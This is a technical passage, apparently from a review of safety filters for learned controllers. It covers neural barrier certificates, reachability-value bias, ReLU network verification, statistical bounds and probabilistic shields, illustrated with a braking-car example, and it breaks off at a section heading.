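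The measured errors are too large for this bound to guarantee much over a whole episode. For five robots, the root-mean-square value of ν was 0.05 m/s. If this figure applies to obstacles, for which C was at most 0.83, the bound is about 4% per step. Summed over steps, it exceeds 100% after 25 steps, and episodes can last 1,000. The evidence for the robots' safety therefore comes from the tests, in which they collided in 0.7% of episodes, rather than from the theorem.

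For robots that control their acceleration, the error from discrete time steps can use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements for these robots. They flew small quadrotors without a filter, three or five at a time, and 17 of 18 flights ended with every drone at its goal and no contact. In the other flight, two drones accurately followed the policy's commands, which steered them into each other in a narrow gap between obstacles.

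## What guarantee survives when the certificate is a neural network?

A certificate guarantees safety only if every state in its zero-sublevel set satisfies the constraint and has some action that keeps the system in the set. An engineer can check both conditions by hand for a short formula like the braking car's. A neural network trained to approximate such a formula might meet them at only 99.9% of states. The guarantee then no longer holds, and a reward-seeking policy can steer the system into the states where the conditions fail.

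Researchers use neural networks because grid solutions of the reachability equation become impractical beyond about six state variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables require 10¹² grid points. A network needs no grid because it stores the function in its weights, but training does not prove that the function is a certificate.

### How a network learns a barrier function

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network B misses the barrier conditions on a batch of sampled states. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give a typical recipe. With safe states at or below zero, their loss penalizes

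- states that satisfy the constraint but where B is not clearly negative;
- states that violate the constraint but where B is not clearly positive, with an extra penalty for the worst of them;
- states that satisfy the constraint but where even the best action lets B rise too fast, so that minᵤ ∇B(x) · (f₀(x) + G(x)u) + αB(x) > 0.

Training starts with the first two penalties and gradually adds the third.

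These penalties conflict. A car 4 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s satisfies the constraint, so the first penalty pushes B below zero there. But the car can no longer stop in time, so any valid barrier must be positive there. Even a valid barrier therefore has a loss above zero, and a low loss doesn't show that a barrier is valid. Vertovec and colleagues themselves call this kind of learning "somewhat heuristic".

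In their work on four-legged robots, Ju and colleagues instead label a state safe if the simulated robot gets through the next H steps without a failure. This catches states that look fine but from which failure is already unavoidable, as long as the failure comes within H steps. The label also depends on the policy that produced the run, so a state may be labeled unsafe even though a better policy could avoid the failure. So that the network still detects unsafe states once failures become rare, they keep unsafe examples in a separate memory and draw a fixed share of every batch from it.

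### The discounted reachability equation

A neural reachability function needs no such labels, because the constraint function h supplies the training signal. The undiscounted equation, F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)}, has false solutions that repeated updates cannot escape. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, replaced it with the discounted equation that Yu and colleagues later used:

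F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F(x′)}.

To approximate the maximal safe set, F(x′) is the lowest value that any available action can reach.

The discount γ removes the false solutions because each update now multiplies the error by at most γ, as it does for the cost value function. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues) uses the same property to connect reachable sets with reinforcement learning for systems whose dynamics are unknown.

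The algorithm samples a transition, computes the right side of the equation with the current network, and adjusts the weights to bring F(x) closer to that value. If the dynamics are known, it can also draw random states and reduce the mismatch between the two sides without running the system. Hsu and colleagues point out that the network also learns from near misses, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 provides no training signal until a failure occurs.

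### Discounting makes lost states look safe

Discounting causes the bias that shifted the braking car's boundary earlier, and the bias remains even if the network solves the equation perfectly. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable violation and 0.5 from then on. With γ = 0.9, each value of F in the table is −0.1 plus 0.9 times the value in the row above.

| Steps before the violation | True worst value of h | Discounted F |
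|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.016 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.114 |

Four steps before the violation, F is negative, so a filter that relies on it would accept the state. In general, F is −1 + 1.5γᵏ at k steps before the violation. With γ = 0.99, the error occurs at states 41 or more steps before the violation, and with γ = 0.999, it occurs at states 406 or more steps before. If a robot acts 50 times per second, 41 steps take only 0.8 s.

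The discounted equation replaces part of the maximum with h, which is never larger than the maximum, so the discounted F never exceeds the true one. An exact solution to the discounted equation therefore accepts every safe state and some unsafe ones.

A designer can reduce the bias by limiting how negative h becomes, since only the sign of h defines the constraint. If h never falls below −0.1, F in this example stays positive up to 17 steps before the violation. If h never falls below zero, F is 0.5γᵏ, which is always positive, so the bias disappears. But every safe state then has a value of exactly zero, and a state 40 steps before the violation has a value of 0.007, so a network with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish them.

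*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its value function from an accumulated running cost instead of a maximum. The paper proves that the exact function is negative at precisely the states from which the system reaches a target set. A trained network only approximates that function, and the experiments measure the error against a numerical solution on one classical benchmark.

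### Errors that a better equation can't fix

*Approximation error* comes from limited network size and training. At 5.2 m and 10 m/s, the car's true certificate value is 0.3, so an error of −0.35 is enough to make a lost state look safe. Taking the minimum over actions adds a downward bias because it favours actions whose values the network underestimates. If ten actions are equally good and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest estimate is on average 0.31 below the true value.

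Other errors arise outside the training data. Suppose a network learned the car's stopping distance perfectly for speeds up to 10 m/s. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and far from the data these functions continue in a straight line. If this one continues at the slope it learned between 9 and 10 m/s, it predicts a stopping distance of 10.5 m at 15 m/s, but the car needs 12 m.

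A discount closer to 1 doesn't help with either problem, and more training on the same data doesn't help with the second. Ju and colleagues train several networks from different random weights and rely on the more pessimistic predictions. Disagreement between the networks is some evidence that the state is unfamiliar. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and they might all extrapolate the stopping distance along nearly the same line.

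### Exact verification of ReLU networks

The most rigorous remedy is to prove, after training, that the network is a valid barrier. This is easiest for networks built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, B(x) = w·x + b. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and has a constant gradient w in each.

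For a system with dynamics ẋ = f(x), Nagumo's condition becomes w·f(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary point in the piece. The condition is harder to check where pieces meet, because the network has no gradient there. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) handles these points by checking every combination of pieces that meet at the boundary, which means 1,023 combinations if ten pieces share a point.

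Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that it is enough to check each piece by itself, and only those that contain a proper section of the boundary rather than just a corner or an edge. Their condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a failed check proves that the certificate is wrong. The method has three steps:

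1. Take one state where the network is positive and one where it is negative, and keep halving the line between them to find a piece that the boundary crosses.
2. Move to neighbouring pieces through the faces that the boundary crosses, until no new pieces turn up.
3. In each piece, search for a boundary point where the system moves outwards.

In the third step, a numerical optimizer first looks for such a point. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, a *satisfiability solver* tries to prove that none exists. This is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. The second step assumes that the boundary is connected.

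Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems, with these among the largest:

| State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 + 64 | 3.6 minutes | Valid |
| 2 | 96 + 96 | 13 minutes | Invalid |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 5.5 hours | Valid |
| 4 | 48 | 2.8 hours | Valid |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours | Invalid |
| 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | Valid |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours | Invalid |

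Seven of the 24 networks were invalid, which shows that invalid candidates are not rare. The proportion depends on how carefully these networks were trained, so it isn't a general failure rate for neural barriers. The 2023 method confirmed only five networks, all for the two-variable system. On the others, it returned no result or ran out of memory.

Grids stop being practical at roughly six variables, so these experiments don't reach the systems for which researchers most need networks. The tested systems also have no free control input. A proof for such a system shows that one fixed controller keeps the state in the set, and a filter can use that controller as its fallback.

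Training can make a barrier easier to verify. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) adds a term to the training loss that reduces the number of pieces along the boundary, and reports much faster verification with no drop in the barrier's quality.

### Counterexamples and bounds

*Counterexample-guided* training also uses a solver, which searches for a state where the network violates a barrier condition. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds that state to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the search. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid barrier. But the loop may never finish, because fixing the network at one state can make it violate a condition at another.

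The solver is usually the slow part. Vertovec and colleagues replace it with *linear bound propagation*, which encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 2, for example, max(0, z) lies between 0 and ⅔(z + 1). Combining such lines layer by layer gives linear bounds on the whole network over a small region of states. They extend this to the network's gradient and combine it with bounds on the dynamics. A linear bound over a triangle is largest at a corner, so checking the corners covers every state inside. If the bounds are too loose to prove or refute the condition, the method splits the region and tries again.

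The method fully verified all six test networks. Two of them, each with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 s and 5.8 s, while the solver dReal took 635 s and 1,820 s. The largest network, with 512 neurons, took 145 s, and dReal timed out on it. The hardest case took 36 minutes and involved more than three million regions. The benchmarks include a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables and a force that the controller sets.

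These proofs cover a bounded box of states. The cart's constraint limits only its position, so the certified set could reach the edge of the box in speed or pole angle, and the conditions that Vertovec and colleagues check don't rule out the system leaving the box there. Their proofs, like those of Ren and colleagues, also assume continuous time and exact dynamics, so a controller that acts at intervals still needs the corrections described earlier for barrier functions.

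Bounds can also be computed forward in time, covering every state a learned policy can reach. Suppose they show that a car's policy brakes at between 8 and 10 m/s² from every starting state with 8 to 8.2 m of room and a speed of at most 10 m/s, and in every state that follows. The car then needs at most 6.76 m to stop, which leaves at least 1.24 m to spare. This *reachable-set* proof needs no certificate, but it holds only for one version of the policy and one box of starting states. For more complicated systems, the computed sets also tend to grow at every step until they are too large to prove anything.

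A third approach tests individual states and uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change, to cover the states between them. Suppose a quantity must never exceed zero, and it changes by at most twice the largest change in any state variable. If the quantity is −0.1 or lower at every test point, and every state is within 0.05 of a test point in each variable, then the quantity is at most zero everywhere. For the car, with distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, this takes 20,000 tests. With six variables that each span 10 units, it takes 10¹² tests, as many as there are points in the grid that the network was meant to replace.

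The argument also requires a margin. At 5.5 m and 10 m/s, even full braking leaves the car's exact certificate at zero, but the test requires −0.1. The exact certificate would therefore fail, and the network must learn a more conservative one. The Lipschitz constant is also hard to keep small. Ju and colleagues penalize steep gradients during training, which makes their network smoother on average but doesn't limit its steepest slope.

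### What a clean random test proves

The number of samples needed for random testing does not grow with the number of state variables. Suppose a tester draws N states independently and the finished network passes at all of them. If more than 1% of states failed, the chance of this result would be below 0.99ᴺ, which is less than one in a million for N = 1,375. The tester can therefore claim, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that at most 1% of states fail.

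The network must not have been trained on the samples. Scenario methods extend the argument to certificates fitted to the samples themselves, but they generally need more samples as the number of fitted parameters grows, which is a problem for networks with thousands of weights.

A *conformal* bound uses the samples to correct the network. The tester takes 99 new states, computes the true value of F at each with a slower method, and records how far the network's value falls below it. The largest shortfall is q. For another state from the same distribution, the chance of a larger shortfall is at most 1 in 100. If the filter accepts only states where the network gives −q or less, the chance that the next state is both unsafe and accepted is at most 1%.

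Both bounds hold only under the distribution that produced the samples, which can make them almost useless for a filter. The textbook certificate for the car, −d + v²/20, wrongly accepts a thin strip of states just short of the true stopping distance. If distances range uniformly up to 100 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, the strip contains only 0.26% of states, so the claim that at most 1% fail is true. But suppose a least-restrictive filter uses this certificate on a car that starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, with a policy that always coasts. The filter lets the car coast until it is 5 m away and can no longer stop, so every such trip ends in a collision.

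Testing whole trips with the filter and policy in place avoids this mismatch. After 1,375 trips without a violation, the tester can claim that at most 1% of trips fail, provided the trips in service come from the same distribution. The claim applies only to the policy tested. A 1% failure rate is too high for a car, and showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 13.8 million trips without a violation.

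### Building the network to fit the proof

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) reverse the usual order by designing a barrier by hand, verifying it, and then constructing a network that satisfies it.

Their vehicle follows the *kinematic bicycle model*, which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel. It must stay at least a distance R from a fixed point. Let r be the vehicle's distance from that point and ξ its heading, with 0° pointing directly away and 180° directly towards it. With the sign convention used for h, the barrier is

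B = 1/r − (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R,

where σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra room the vehicle needs when it faces the obstacle. With R = 4 m and σ = 0.48, it must keep 4 m away when pointing away, 4.7 m when side-on and 7.7 m when head-on.

A verification program checks that at least one safe steering angle always exists within the steering limits. It has to search only over headings, because Ferlez and colleagues prove that an angle that is safe at the boundary is also safe farther out with the same heading, and at any speed up to a chosen maximum. For each heading, the safe angles form an interval. A second program builds a ReLU network out of straight segments that stay inside this interval, so its output is safe by construction. The filter replaces unsafe proposals with this network's output. Because the barrier doesn't include speed, the filter steers but never brakes.

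In CARLA, a driving simulator, the filter reduced collisions with single pedestrian obstacles by 99.4% to 100%. The proof doesn't rule out the remaining collisions because it uses the bicycle model, which only approximates CARLA's four-wheeled cars. The method also requires someone to design and analyse a barrier by hand, so it doesn't help with systems too complicated for that.

### Checking the network at runtime

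A rollout filter removes the need to verify the network across the whole state space, because it tests each state just before the system would enter it.

With γ = 0.9, for example, even a perfectly trained reachability network accepts the state at 5 m and 10 m/s, from which the car crashes even under full braking. A rollout filter rejects any action that leads there because it simulates the braking and detects the crash. A weak fallback network only makes such a filter intervene more often.

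Hsu and colleagues say this approach treats the learned controller as an "untrusted oracle". The network outputs a way to reach safety, and the simulation tests whether it works. One method they review trains a safety controller against a second network that learns to produce the worst disturbances. A runtime check against all allowed disturbances then restores a robust guarantee but makes the filter more cautious. Another method simulates only a random sample of disturbances and provides a probabilistic guarantee.

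The proof still needs a known safe set in which every simulation must end, and the safety of that set can't depend on the network. Parked positions work for the car, but a four-legged robot has no obvious equivalent, because a push can topple it even while it stands still. Its designer could use a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which a controller brings the robot back to a stable stance. Hsu and colleagues note that such a region is a safe set if it contains no state that violates the constraint. The region can be small, and the robot's motion near the stance is often simple enough for a proof using classical control theory.

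The guarantee also depends on the model of the dynamics. If the simulation assumes new brakes but the car has worn ones, the filter lets the car coast at 10 m/s from 7 m to 6 m away from the obstacle. The car needs 6.76 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

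## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are random or unknown?

A safety filter designed for a car with new brakes can't guarantee that the car will avoid collisions once the brakes wear. If engineers know how worn the brakes can get, they can design the filter for the worst case and still rule out collisions. If the randomness in the dynamics has no firm limit, or if engineers have to learn the dynamics from data, they can usually guarantee safety only with some probability.

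### Planning for the worst disturbance

A set of states is *robustly control-invariant* if each state in it has a single action that keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance.

Suppose the braking car's brakes deliver between 80% and 100% of the braking that the controller requests, and this share can change at every step. Full braking is then guaranteed to slow the car by at least 0.8 m/s per step, instead of 1 m/s. The car's largest robust safe set contains the states with enough room to stop at 8 m/s².

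| Speed | Room needed with exact brakes | Room needed if braking may be 20% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.12 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.50 m | 1.82 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.50 m | 6.76 m |

With 6 m left at 10 m/s, a car with exact brakes could choose any braking from 5 to 10 m/s², but now no action is safe against every disturbance. With 7.5 m left at the same speed, a car with exact brakes could coast for another step. The robust filter must request at least 2.5 m/s², because the brakes may deliver only 2 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² would slow the car to 9.8 m/s with 6.5 m left, exactly the room it needs. If the brakes are usually in good condition, most of this caution is unnecessary.

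### Noise without a bound

Suppose a drone hovers in a corridor with a wall 50 cm away on each side. At every step, the controller returns it to the middle, and then a gust pushes it sideways by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A normal distribution has no largest value, so every step has some chance of hitting a wall, here about 1 in 1.7 million. At ten steps per second, the drone hits a wall after 48 hours on average, and the probability that it never hits one is zero. No controller could do better, because the middle is already the safest place.

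The same happens in any system where the chance of a violation within some fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum. No state is then safe forever, so the engineer can only limit the risk over a finite period.

Unbounded noise doesn't always have this effect. If a car's tyres slip at random but a parked car stays parked, the danger ends when the car stops, so its risk of ever colliding can be small, though not zero.

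### Blocking actions by their risk

Suppose that each time the car brakes, there is a 1% chance that the tyres slip and it doesn't slow down. The tyres could slip every time, so a shield that rules out all violations would not accept a moving car at any distance. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that such shields may block most actions, because they reject any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a bad state.

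A *probabilistic shield* accepts some risk. It first computes the lowest achievable probability V(s) of ever reaching a bad state from each state s. V is 1 in bad states, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

V(s) = min over actions a of [average of V(s′)],

where s′ is the random next state. The risk of an action is the average of V(s′) after that action, which assumes that the controller behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks the action if its risk exceeds a threshold δ.

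The table gives these risks for the car at 10 m/s when it can only coast or brake fully.

| Distance | Risk if it brakes now | Risk if it coasts for one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m | 9.6% | 100% |
| 6.5 m | 0.29% | 9.6% |
| 7.5 m | 0.005% | 0.29% |

The shield lets the car coast from 7.5 m or more with a threshold of 1%, and from 8 m or more with a threshold of 0.1%. At 5.5 m, neither action passes, but the car must still take one.

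*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software toolkit that computes shields of this type and connects them to standard training code. When no action passes, the shield allows the lowest-risk actions, so a run can exceed the threshold even when the shield works as designed.

They tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a grid where an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. On these tiles, it had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. They plot the violations, averaged over five training runs, and describe the result for both thresholds as "only a small number of safety violations". The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

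### A limit per step is not a limit per run

If a robot has a 0.1% chance of failure on each of 1,000 independent steps, it fails in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of runs. To keep the failure rate per run below 5%, the risk per step must be below about 0.005%.

A threshold shield does not necessarily avoid this problem, even though the risk it assigns to each action includes everything that could happen later. The calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour after that action, but the policy may take another risk instead.

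In an example by Heck and colleagues, a robot has to pass through three areas. In each of the first two, it can take a safe path or a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The third area fails 10% of the time whatever the robot does. Taking only the first shortcut has a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, so a shield with a 20% threshold allows it. If the robot gets through the first area, taking the second shortcut also has a risk of 19% from that point on, so the shield allows that too. A robot that takes both shortcuts fails in 27.1% of runs, which is above the threshold.

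A shield can prevent this by keeping a running total of the extra risk. At each step, it adds

(probability of getting this far) × (risk of the action − lowest achievable risk).

The robot's lowest achievable risk is 10%, so a limit of 20% allows ten percentage points of added risk. The first shortcut adds 9 points and the second would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks the second.

This running total still covers only the path that the robot took. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to room A or room B, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on failures is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot heads for the fatal exit in room A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in room B. Blocking the fatal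 exit in either room therefore interferes with an acceptable policy, while blocking neither allows the policy that always fails.

Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield that both enforces the limit on every policy and leaves every acceptable policy unchanged. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, so the shields by Alshiekh and colleagues can do both.

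The shield can still enforce the limit if where it allows the risk is fixed in advance, for example by permitting the fatal exit in room A but never in room B. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if permitting any further policy would break the limit. Their algorithm works towards a saturated shield, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. It then considers situations and actions from earlier runs, and permits each action if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. Their online version makes these changes between episodes, because changing the shield during an episode would invalidate the guarantee.

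They compared this online shield with a threshold shield that limits how far an action may raise the risk above the lowest achievable level. The table gives the probability of failure and, in brackets, the share of actions the shield allowed. The greedy agents ignored safety.

| Task and agent | Limit | No shield | Threshold shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 1.0% (79.0%) |
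| Small drone task, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (53.8%) |
| Small drone task, random | 1% | 96.2% | 5.2% (83.9%) | 0.0% (72.1%) |
| Large drone task, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% (91.5%) | 19.7% (73.3%) |

In the last row, the threshold shield stayed within the limit and allowed more actions, but nothing guaranteed this beforehand. The online shield's guarantee requires exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. Building the online shield also takes a lot of data, because it learns separately about each sequence of past states and actions.

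### Supermartingale certificates

Random systems also have a counterpart to the zero-sublevel set. Let V be a function that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the constraint is violated, and satisfies

average of V(x′) ≤ V(x)

for some action at every other state x. If the controller always takes such an action, V is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose next value is never higher on average than its current one.

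The probability of ever violating the constraint is then at most V(x₀). If each run stops at its first violation, the average of V can't rise above V(x₀), and V is at least 1 in every run that ends in a violation. So when V(x₀) ≤ 0.05, at most 5% of runs can violate the constraint, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05.

The states with V(x) ≤ ε form the zero-sublevel set of V − ε. From each of them, the controller can keep the probability of ever violating the constraint at or below ε. Unlike an ordinary certified set, however, this set need not be invariant. For the slipping car, the lowest achievable risk is itself a valid V. At 6.5 m and 10 m/s, it is 0.289%. If the car brakes and the tyres grip, V falls to 0.195%, and if they slip, it jumps to 9.56%. The average is

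0.99 × 0.195% + 0.01 × 9.56% = 0.289%.

The car therefore satisfies the condition exactly, although a single slip can take it far outside the set with V ≤ 1%. When ε = 0, the average can stay at zero only if V is zero at almost every possible next state, so the set is invariant with probability one, much like an ordinary certified set.

The hovering drone has no useful certificate of this kind, since it will eventually hit a wall. A weaker condition lets the average of V rise by up to c per step, which limits the probability of a violation within T steps to V(x₀) + cT. For the drone, V can be 0 in the corridor and 1 after a collision, with c about 1 in 1.7 million, which limits the risk of a collision over one hour to about 2%.

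An engineer can use any upper estimate of the lowest achievable risk as V, provided it meets the conditions. If V is a neural network, someone must verify the conditions at every relevant state, as with any neural certificate.

### A shield for every plausible model

These calculations assume the engineer knows the probabilities. Suppose a test driver observes 10 slips in 1,000 braking steps. The best single estimate of the slip probability is 1%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. Braking from 6.5 m at 10 m/s has a risk of 0.29% if the slip probability is 1%, but 0.94% if it is 1.83%. A shield that uses the single estimate could understate the risk by a factor of about three.

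*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes an interval for each transition probability from recorded samples, then builds a shield that works for every model within these intervals. The shield uses a function β that meets the supermartingale condition even when an adversary picks the worst of these models at each step.

Their shield starts with a budget equal to the acceptable probability of a violation. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it must also assign a budget to each possible next state. Each of these budgets must be at least the value of β in that state, and their average must not exceed the current budget under any model in the set. In the two-room example, the agent could assign 100% to room A and 0% to room B, which averages 50%. The shield would then allow the fatal exit only in room A.

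The shield avoids the conflict that Heck and colleagues identified because the agent specifies in advance how much risk it will take in each possible future, so the shield doesn't have to estimate it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield's rules is safe for every model in the set. If β is exact and the shield distinguishes all the states, the best safe policy for the set also remains available. If β is inexact, the reward may be lower, but the policy is still safe.

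The proof applies to the real system only if the true transition probabilities lie within the learned intervals. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities, such as 95% confidence that the intervals are correct and, if they are, at most a 1% chance that a run violates the constraint. Samples alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so the method also needs to know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability a possible transition can have.

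The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on single estimates often missed it when they had few samples. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. The tests used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would complete 15 without a failure 46% of the time, so the proof is stronger evidence than these tests.

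### Gaussian processes and a backup controller

Intervals for every state and action require a finite model. For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a *Gaussian process* to learn the dynamics. This is a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows where data are scarce.

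The filter works like model predictive shielding with a backup controller, but for each future step it predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraint, and the last one must lie within a known invariant set.

To limit the risk of a whole run, the method gives each step a risk allowance εₜ and requires the allowances to add up to at most ε. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, so the run fails with probability at most ε, even when the risks are not independent.

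The proof assumes that the backup controller keeps the system in its invariant set under every disturbance and measurement error. It also assumes that the Gaussian process's error estimates are correct and that the predicted states are nearly normally distributed. The first assumption can't hold exactly in the paper's setting, because the measurement noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded. A long enough series of large errors could make a linear controller tip over the pole it is supposed to balance.

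Another weak point is the size of the ellipsoids, which Goodall and Belardinelli choose from a one-dimensional normal distribution. With εₜ = 0.001%, a normally distributed state with four variables, such as that of a cart with a pole, lies outside the ellipsoid about 0.11% of the time. The chance of crossing any single linear limit is still at most 0.001% at each predicted step, but these chances add up over several limits and steps.

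At the end of training, the filtered policies had no violations in any of ten environments, each with five training runs. They violated the constraint early in training, before the Gaussian process had learned to estimate its errors. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the filter guaranteed a 90% chance of a safe run, but the known invariant set was too small for the learned policy to do anything useful. The filter overrode the policy at every step, so the robot stayed upright without hopping forward.

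### Rules about sequences of events

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, apply the same kind of risk budget to rules that a finite automaton can track, such as "return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". They combine each state with the automaton's state, so breaking the rule means reaching a bad combined state. The system learns a task policy and a backup policy. At step t, it accepts an action only if the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy is below εₜ.

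For runs of unlimited length, they suggest

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to exactly ε. With ε = 5%, the first step may use about 3%, but the hundredth may use only 0.0003%. The shield therefore becomes much stricter as the run continues.

Under their safety theorem, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the backup policy's risk from the starting state is below ε and the allowances add up to at most ε. As stated, this is slightly wrong, because the starting risk and the allowances can add up to more than ε. Suppose ε is 5% and the robot's first step has an unavoidable 4.9% chance of failure, after which the backup policy is perfectly safe. On the second step, the allowance is 0.76%, so the shield accepts an action with a risk of 0.7%. The total risk is then about 5.6%. The theorem holds if the starting risk and the allowances together stay below ε. The Gaussian-process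 method doesn't have this problem, because its runs start in the invariant set.

The method has three versions. The exact version requires all the transition probabilities to be known, the model-based version estimates them, and the model-free version learns the risks directly. All three assume that any excessive risk shows up within a fixed number of steps, as it does for a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

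The model-based guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. The number of visits to each state and action must grow with

(number of steps / allowed risk)² × number of states.

For the braking car's grid, with 1,111 states, a ten-step horizon and a risk of 0.005% per step, this expression is about 4 × 10¹³. The model-free version's guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

In tests on small finite environments, both the learning and exact versions usually met the required safety level, with most failures in the larger environments. On a media-streaming task, the exact version was safe in 95.1% of episodes (±0.9 points), against a target of 96%. The exact version earned more reward on all four comparison tasks than ProbShield, which has the agent divide its risk budget among the possible next states. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger and more complicated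 set of actions. They also tested a neural-network version on the Atari game *Seaquest*. It earned more reward than the other methods and rarely broke the rules, but its safety depends on the learned model being accurate, which nobody has proved.

### Adapting to changed dynamics

Each of these learned models describes one system, but friction or weight can change between runs. Kwon and colleagues' adaptive shield represents the dynamics as a weighted sum of functions that neural networks learned in advance. During a run, it adjusts only the sum's coefficients to fit recent observations, which takes little computation and doesn't require retraining the policy.

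The shield sets its safety margin with a conformal bound on recent prediction errors. The basic form of this bound holds only if the next error comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, which isn't true if the car has just driven onto ice. An adaptive version adjusts the margin, but only after new errors occur.

The analysis covers only the average rate of violations. If each violating step counts as 1, a limit of 0.01 on this average allows ten violations in every 1,000 steps indefinitely. In simulated robot tasks, the method by Kwon and colleagues balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives they tested, including under physical conditions absent from training.

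## What if the state is hidden or the constraint cannot be written as a formula?

The braking car's controller can use the certificate −d + S(v) only if it has access to the car's distance d and speed v, and someone has defined failure as d < 0. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, its cameras may not show where the sweets lie inside the bag, and its designer may have no formula for which positions of arm, bag and sweets count as a spill.

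### A distance sensor that can be wrong by half a metre

Suppose the car's distance sensor can be off by up to 0.5 m in either direction, while its speedometer is exact. At 10 m/s, a reading of 6 m may mean that the obstacle is only 5.5 m away. A filter that trusts the reading lets the car brake at 5 m/s². If the true distance is 5.5 m, the car is then 4.5 m away at 9.5 m/s and needs 5 m to stop. The filter must therefore subtract 0.5 m from each reading, which gives the certificate

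F = −(d_read − 0.5) + S(v).

| Reading at 10 m/s | Weakest braking allowed if the reading is exact | Weakest braking allowed with an error of up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m | 10 m/s² | None passes |
| 6.0 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 6.5 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 7.0 m | 0 | 0 |

The sensor may also read 0.5 m short, so a car at 10 m/s may need 6.5 m of actual room before the filter can certify it, although 5.5 m is enough to stop. Speed error increases the room needed further. If the true speed could be 10.5 m/s, the stopping distance alone rises to 6.05 m.

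A fixed margin works for this car because if full braking is safe from the nearest possible distance, it is also safe from every greater one. Other problems lack this property. If an obstacle blocks either the left or the right lane and the car is too close to stop, the driver can avoid it only by swerving into the free lane. A driver who can't see which lane is free has no action that is safe in both cases, and adding a margin to the distance doesn't help.

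### Shields for partially observable problems

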